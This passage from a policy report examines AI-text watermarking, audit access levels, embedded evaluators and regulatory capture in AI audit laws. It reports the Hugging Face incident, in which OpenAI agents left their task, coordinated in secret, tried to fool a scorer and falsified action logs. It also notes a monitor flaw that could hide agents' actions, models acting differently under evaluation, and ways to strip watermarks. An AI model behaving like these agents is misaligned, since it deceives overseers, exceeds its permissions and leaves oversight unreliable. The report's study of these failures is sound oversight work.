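The bonus for listed words only works where the model has a real choice of what to write next. After "two plus two equals", almost any model will write "four" whether or not the word is on the list. Mathematics, computer code and factual prose therefore carry a weaker watermark than a story of the same length.

### SynthID-Text and the test on Gemini

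Watermarking with a list of favoured words slightly distorts what the model writes. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this distortion on average. It draws several candidate words using the model's normal probabilities, then holds a tournament among them. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a random score, and the candidate with the higher score wins each pairing.

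Suppose the model would write "cold" 60 per cent of the time and "windy" 40 per cent, and the software draws two candidates. Both are "cold" in 36 per cent of cases. One is "cold" and the other "windy" in 48 per cent, and since the scores are random, "cold" wins half of those. Altogether "cold" comes out

36% + 24% = 60%

of the time, exactly as before. But the winners have higher scores than chance predicts, and a detector with the key can measure this over a long passage. Nature Asia notes that the method also has a mode that makes the mark stronger at a slight cost in quality.

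Google tested the undistorted mode on live users of its Gemini chatbot, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and that people who compared answers side by side saw none either. This was good evidence that a watermark need not make a chatbot worse. The test did not measure whether watermarks survive editing or whether anyone would check for them.

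Google DeepMind's researchers believed Gemini's watermark was the first used on AI-generated text at large scale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Google released the code for SynthID's text watermark in October 2024, when it was already marking images, audio and video with other versions of SynthID. Google had marked more than 10 billion items by early 2026, according to the Substack newsletter mvidmar. Competitors have also adopted SynthID. OpenAI added it to audio in July 2026, two months after images, and Anthropic's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

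### The watermark OpenAI held back

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an early watermark of this non-distorting kind in 2022, while working at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had not released a text watermark that had been ready for about a year. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it added a watermark and a rival did not.

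OpenAI publicly gave other reasons for holding the watermark back. It said that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language. Later tests have shown that the first concern was justified, so the survey doesn't prove that OpenAI's reasons were commercial. But users' answers to the survey depended on whether a rival also watermarked its text, so a rule that bound every company would prevent much of the loss of users that a company would face if it acted alone.

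Anthropic met resistance to watermarking Claude's text even though a law supported it. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to hide clues about the text's origin. Evidence from Gemini suggests that most users would not notice a watermark, but a company can still lose customers who dislike the idea.

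### From voluntary pledges to legal duties

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated sound and images. The pledge did not cover text and set no penalty for breaking it.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. In January 2026, more than a year after the Act's adoption, an independent expert finished the European Commission's study of how to meet this duty for text, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*.

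In June 2026 the European Commission published a code of practice on how to comply with Article 50 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). An earlier draft concluded that no single technique was enough and called for several layers of marking. The duties in Article 50 are mandatory, but signing the code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations have done so.

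The duty to mark took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The duty to tell readers is much narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, publishers generally have to disclose AI-generated text only if it informs the public about certain matters of public interest and no responsible person has properly reviewed it. Most marked text will therefore reach readers without a visible label.

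California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect at the start of August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text. It originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but an amendment, SB 1000, removed this threshold on 30 September with immediate effect (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Developers must now, where technically feasible, mark each file with the provider, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer the public a free tool for reading the marks (National Law Review, *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws*, 2026). The original act set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

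California's law doesn't name C2PA, but it calls for the kind of information that a C2PA record can hold. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's rules on marking said the California law had helped them define and negotiate those rules, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

### How the marks fare in ordinary use

Adoption was uneven before the duties applied. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. mvidmar surveyed the industry in early 2026 and found that only Google had a text watermark in use. By August most large developers were marking images, and InfoQ (2026) describes them as converging on C2PA, often with an invisible watermark as well.

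Platforms did worse than developers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The test used only one video, but it shows that viewers may not be told a video is AI-generated even when the developer has marked it correctly.

The best recent figures on text watermarking come from OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026. Its designers can use more of the randomness in a model's choices to make the mark easier to detect, but this leaves less variety in what the model writes. Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* reports these results for a detector set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts by mistake.

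| Passage | Share detected |
| --- | --- |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens (about 300 words), unedited | 92–95%, depending on the test |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, up to 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

(For the third row, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) gives 62 per cent.)

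Replacing a few words with synonyms weakens a watermark so much because the pattern at each position depends on the words before it. If a watermark uses the four preceding words, the mark at a position survives only if that word and the four before it are all unchanged. If someone replaces a tenth of the words at random, the mark survives at 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, of positions. If they replace a quarter, it survives at 24 per cent. For the 400-word text in the earlier table, z would fall from 8.0 to about 4.7 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

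Even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent is a serious problem. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 carry the watermark, and the detector finds 95 per cent of those. It flags 475 marked essays and 95 unmarked ones, so one in six accused students did nothing wrong. A stricter threshold would falsely accuse fewer students but miss more marked essays. Even a correct result shows only that the model was involved, since Claude's watermark can appear in a text that a person wrote and Claude translated.

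Better engineering could improve these figures, but probably only up to a point. Theorists have proved, under fairly general assumptions, that no watermark can withstand every attacker. An attacker can make many small changes, keep only those that preserve the quality of the text, and continue until the watermark is gone. This takes more effort than most people would put into disguising an email, but an organised propaganda campaign could automate it.

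### Checking a company's watermark from outside

A regulator also needs to know whether a company is watermarking its output. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested this without the watermark key on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said carried a watermark. He repeatedly asked the model to copy a short text and then choose one of four words. Because the watermark depends on the preceding words, it should bias the choice in the same direction whenever the same text comes first. A published test based on this idea failed to detect any watermark in ten configurations.

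One possible explanation is that SynthID-Text leaves a sequence of words unmarked if it has occurred before. If Anthropic's version also counts words in the user's prompt, the copied text turns the watermark off in the places the test checks. Desyatirikov built such a version on an open model, and the test failed there too.

He then redesigned the test so that the model had to put together a long number itself. Fable's choices shifted with the number, but the choices of two Claude models that had no watermark at the time did not. However, Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. After Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, one developed a shift of the same size. This supports the watermark as the explanation, although an open model without a watermark had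 also shown a shift as large as Fable's.

Anthropic's detector would make the question much easier to answer, but the company controls who may use it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers among those who can apply. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. In both cases the party under inspection supplies the instrument, as in the FT-34 warhead trials. A regulator could reduce this dependence by testing the company's detector on a mix of human writing and AI text that the regulator has generated.

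### Where developers' work was enough and where it wasn't

Developers voluntarily solved much of the engineering problem. Google showed on live traffic that a text watermark could require little computation and be hard to notice, then published the code. When the European deadline came, Anthropic could adapt a method that already worked. Lawmakers would have had a weaker case for requiring text to be marked if no company had shown that it was practical.

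Voluntary work on watermarks did not lead to wide use. OpenAI withheld its text watermark for years, then announced one two months after the European duty began. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) ties the decision to the AI Act and describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. ChatGPT's text will carry the mark by default only in the EU, and developers elsewhere who use OpenAI's models have to switch it on. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but says it does so because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI's different defaults in Europe and America are unusually direct evidence that obligation, rather than lack of a tool, decided whether the company used it.

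Desmarais finds no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work, so a company might comply with the law by using one that a light edit removes. Companies have some reason to choose a weaker watermark, since it interferes less with the text. TextGrain's adjustable budget suggests a remedy. Regulators could set a minimum detection rate for texts of a given length after a given amount of editing, and developers could tune their watermarks to meet it.

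California law requires large platforms to let users inspect a file's provenance information from 1 January 2027, and some cameras to record it from 2028, according to EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. Watermarking is harder to enforce on open models because the watermark is usually a step in the software that picks each word, and a person who runs the model on their own computer can delete that step.

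## Audit tools and evaluators inside AI companies

A regulator can use its own texts to test a company's watermark detector. It is harder for an outsider to tell whether a model would deceive its users, or whether the company tested the model as carefully as it claims. How well an auditor can answer these questions depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish the kinds of access in the table.

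| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's questions | That the model can do a particular harmful thing | Why it did so, and whether untested questions would be worse |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | How close the model came to a different answer | Most of the internal activity |
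| White-box | The weights and all internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | How the model holds up against much stronger attacks, and which abilities its safety training hides | How the company trained and uses the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, staff | How a behaviour arose, and whether the company followed its own rules | Whatever the company left out of its records and its staff don't know or won't say |

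*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and works on any model. But black-box tests give only weak evidence that a model never fails in a particular way. An auditor who runs 3,000 random tests and sees no failure can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. A chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day could still fail thousands of times daily.

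The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this as guaranteed, which now looks too optimistic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's joint work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

With white-box access to a model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing which questions to ask. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly. If a model that refused to discuss nerve agents then gives accurate instructions for making them, its safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it, and anyone who stole the weights could recover it too.

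Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could reduce the risk of theft that comes with deeper access by running their own analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or by working in a secure room at the company.

Calling an AI company or system "audited" means little to the public unless people know how much the auditor could examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through its ordinary interface, with a limited amount of non-public information. The second takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. Auditors interview staff from several departments, read unredacted safety documents, switch off the model's safeguards to see what they were blocking, and examine records of how the company divides its compute.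 The highest level is continuous and meant to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

### Inspect and Petri

Evaluators used to write most of their own testing software, which made it hard for others to repeat their tests. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect, a free, shared testing framework that it develops with the non-profit Meridian Labs. METR and Apollo Research, two of the main independent evaluators, have adopted it.

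A test in Inspect consists mainly of a dataset of tasks, a solver that sets out how the model works on them and which tools it may use, and a scorer that grades the results. If a task requires the model to write and run code, Inspect can run that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from affecting other computers. A second evaluator can run the same test on another model and compare the scores.

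Petri, which Anthropic published in October 2025, runs on top of Inspect and looks for problems that nobody has written a fixed test for. The auditor describes a situation in a sentence or two, such as an assistant that discovers fraud at the company it works for. One AI model then plays the user and invents the emails and software that the tested model encounters, often over dozens of messages. Another model grades the transcript for behaviour such as deception, and the auditor reads the worst cases. The UK institute used an early version when it tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

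Petri lets a small team explore many situations quickly, but the grader can misjudge a transcript, and the tested model may notice that the emails are invented. Its results are better as leads to follow up than as measurements of how often a model misbehaves.

### Private tests and verifiable audits

Some tests are secret too, because a company that saw an auditor's questions about biological weapons could train its model to pass the test, and the questions might help someone build a weapon. One solution is a trusted execution environment, the isolated area of a chip described earlier.

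1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that runs the tests and releases only a score.
2. The chip starts the program and signs a hash of it, so both sides can check that nobody has changed it.
3. The company sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. Only the program can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the tests, releases the score and deletes the rest.

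OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute on a small, old model. The method is only as secure as the chip's isolation. It also limits the auditor to questions prepared in advance, although a good investigator often changes course after a surprising answer.

Even a perfect test of a model is of little use if the company serves its customers a different one. In a verifiable audit, the program that runs the tests would also compute a hash of the model's weights, and the auditor would sign a certificate containing the hash and the results. When the company serves customers, its chips would sign a hash of the weights they have loaded, and anyone could check whether it matches the hash in the certificate. But the company can change a model's behaviour without changing the main weights, for example by rewriting the system prompt or removing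 a filter. The certificate must therefore also cover these parts, and the auditor has to decide which changes require a new audit.

An auditor can check whether a company's public service runs the audited model without special hardware, by comparing their answers. If the audited model says "yes" to a certain question 60 per cent of the time, about 240 of 400 answers from the public service should be "yes", with a typical random variation of about 10. If only 200 are, the company is almost certainly serving something different. The auditor should ask from ordinary customer accounts, because otherwise the company could recognise its questions and send them to the audited model while sending everyone else's to another.

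### The Hugging Face investigation

A certificate for a public model provides no information about models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the message board the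 agents had used. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the required way, which pushed agents towards cheating. Test designers can reduce that pressure by checking that their tasks are solvable.

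At least 96 transcripts contained false entries because agents had made the system record one action while it carried out another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials but could not rule out subtler ones.

The second and third visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 more, with some overlap, from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This was a good check because it compared two separate records, although both came from OpenAI.

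The investigators could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed a full investigation, which would cover the causes of the behaviour and could take weeks or months.

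The investigators could not read most of the evidence either. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and 65 working years to read them all. An AI model could process the whole collection in under seven minutes at the speed OpenAI eventually allowed, 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents.

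Relying on an OpenAI model to summarise the transcripts was a weakness. In one case an agent had submitted harmful code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model would have been safer, though OpenAI might have refused to share its transcripts outside the company.

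OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. They stated that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can trust a redacted report much more when its writers are free to decide whether to make such a statement.

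### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps for slowing AI development. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Companies would then coordinate on the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. The second step faces antitrust obstacles and the third requires verification between rival states, but a company can take the first alone. Anthropic promised to do so, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would too.

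Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already each given METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The essay proposed a broader and more permanent arrangement.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

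METR's placement at Anthropic is much closer to what Amodei described. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

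OpenAI had tried a smaller version before the essay appeared. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI had evidently not found these weaknesses before the review, though an internal team might have done so.

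On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The table compares the placements whose publication terms are best documented.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can't block a report and can request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data |
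| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | A broad summary; they could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert human control | Two reports; OpenAI may request cuts of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its own report, but no results about models used only internally |

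METR's first new task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It therefore resembles consulting more than auditing.

### How independent the evaluators at OpenAI are

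Transluce, a non-profit, is unusually direct about the limits of its access to OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about internal models. This is a serious restriction, because the Hugging Face attack came mostly from such a model. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which it can also take complaints.

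Apollo Research faces a different restriction. If an OpenAI employee tells its evaluators something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. The terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also let Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but also gives it considerable control over facts that only its staff know.

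Critics also object to the rules on contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

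Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two other safety researchers, so he had reason to be angry, but he also knew how the earlier investigation had worked. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case and discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. The published terms largely support the critics' claims about access. METR and Redwood found real flaws under tight restrictions, though, so the findings could still be useful.

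As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Competitors probably care most about this. A company deciding whether to delay a risky model wants to know that its rivals are keeping similar promises, and it cannot learn that from a study of one training run. METR's wider remit at Anthropic could provide such evidence, but only about Anthropic.

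### Too few auditors

The two largest placements with published staff numbers have six people each. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades.

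Investigating incidents could take up much of the available time. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. If each took three people six days to investigate, as the Hugging Face attack did, the work would take 1,440 person-days, or about six working years for one person. Many of the incidents were presumably simpler, but the Hugging Face investigation was incomplete.

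More money would help, though its source affects how much the public can trust the results. METR and Transluce refuse payment from OpenAI for their assessments, but both rely on the company for computing. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding. A consultancy can hire faster than a non-profit, but it has more to lose if it offends a large client.

Evaluators that take no fee still depend on companies for future access. METR acknowledges that the Hugging Face investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from admitting outsiders in future, and that this affected what they drafted and redacted. The investigators stand by their conclusions. Laws that require audits could remove some of this pressure, because a company could no longer respond to criticism by refusing outside evaluators.

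Companies have their own reason to limit evaluators' access. They fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. The shortage of evaluators adds to this concern because rivals may share the same ones. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules make it easier for companies to let evaluators in, but cooling-off periods also keep qualified people out of work that few others can do.

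## When AI developers design the instruments that govern them

OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators address one part of a wider problem, regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules or oversight to serve itself at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. On that definition, a developer that taught a regulator how to test models properly would have captured it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the narrower sense, in which private welfare takes priority over public welfare. They consider industry participation an important part of policymaking, although it can lead to capture.

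### Money, expertise, agendas and instruments

Money is the most familiar route to capture. Companies pay lobbyists, donate to politicians and hire former officials. Expertise is a less visible route. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who know how little they understand turn to those who know more, which in AI mostly means the dominant companies. A third route is agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials work on.

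Wei and colleagues drew on 17 interviews with experts. Agenda-setting came up in 15, more than any other channel. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in nine. Deference to the industry's status and influence over the media came up in seven each. These figures count the experts who worried about each channel and don't measure how much it changed any law.

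*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more recent study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common were influence over public debate and knowledge, and attempts to get round laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the examples include former policymakers who took jobs with AI companies, and officials who owned shares in companies they regulated. The study describes the methods well, but a count of instances can't show whether the rules would have been better without them.

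The fourth route is control of the measuring instrument, and it matters most for the tools in this field. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that gives dangerous help on more than half of a set of questions about weapons. Suppose also that a certain model gives such help in 20 per cent of attempts at each question. If the tester asks each question once, the model fails on about 20 per cent of the questions and the company may release it. If the tester asks ten times and counts any success, the share is

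1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%,

and the law bans the model. Whoever chooses the number of attempts therefore decides the outcome, without changing a word of the law or lobbying a single politician.

### How California's audit laws changed

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 covers which auditors the state should recognise as experts in AI risk, and AB 1405 covers who may sell audits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the first bill and shows how much it changed.

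| Version of SB 813 | Who would set or apply the standards | What a company would gain in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First AI version, 2025 | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | A defence against injury and damage claims if its system was certified |
| Later in 2025 | The same | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut |
| June 2026 | Auditors, using standards from a new state commission | Nothing |
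| Final law, September 2026 | Verifiers designated by the Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit |

The first version would have created the strongest incentive for capture, because a private certifier would have been selling a certificate worth a great deal to a company facing lawsuits. The final law gives companies much less, but its wording is still odd. It makes the fact that an audit took place relevant without mentioning the result, which a court would presumably also want to know.

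By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers the applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. The company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, but payment can't depend on the findings. Companies don't have to hire a verifier. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

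The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the June version unless it was amended, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, opposed the bill outright and warned of conflicting state rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records both objections and lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and Omidyar Network among its supporters. The final law drops the commission whose expertise the Chamber doubted, but that commission would also have written public standards for auditors to apply.

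AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), starting in 2029, two years later than an earlier version proposed, only registered auditors may sell audits covered by the law. The law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. People can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove the auditor or refer the case to the attorney general.

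The final law weakened the rule on auditors changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. Its general ban on relationships that would impair independence might cover some former employees, but auditors can apply for a job with the company as soon as they finish the audit.

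### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

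Each company writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, and the auditor checks only whether the company has complied. A company with lax thresholds could therefore pass easily. The audit would still be useful, because a company that doesn't follow its published standard could be fined up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

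OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns raised by Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets. This is not enough to show regulatory capture, because clear qualifications can exclude incompetent auditors as well as ones the companies would find inconvenient, and the companies accepted an annual duty that California had not imposed.

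The White House accord of 29 September 2026 imposes no duty. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies don't have to publish the audit results, and the accord carries no penalties (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

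A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticises the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, an agreement that CFIUS makes with a company to reduce such risks must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord says the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can show that a company has violated a statement of belief. It uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so its firmest promise is that they will develop their own standards together.

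| Measure | Must companies have an audit? | Who approves or chooses the auditor? | Who pays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The state registers auditors and designates verifiers; the company chooses among them | The audited company may pay |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The company, subject to rules on competence and financial ties | The company |
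| White House accord | No binding duty | The company | Presumably the company |

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that two members of Congress released for discussion in June 2026, would combine parts of the two state approaches. A federal centre would license verifiers, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year.

### Paid by the issuer, delegated to the manufacturer

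All these arrangements let the company choose its auditor, much as banks chose their credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them. This was partly because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, but an agency that tightened its standards also risked losing business to its competitors.

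A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay the full fee only to the one it hired. Such shopping inflates results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and their errors are independent. A company that tries n auditors and publishes only the best result gets a pass with probability

1 − 0.9^n,

or 27 per cent with three auditors and 41 per cent with five. Illinois makes this harder by requiring publication of each audit under the act, though a company could still sound out auditors before hiring one.

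California and Illinois both forbid paying auditors based on an audit's result. This removes the most direct incentive, but an auditor on a flat fee still wants the company to hire it again next year. The pressure could be worse in AI than in ratings, because an auditor of the most advanced models has only a few possible clients.

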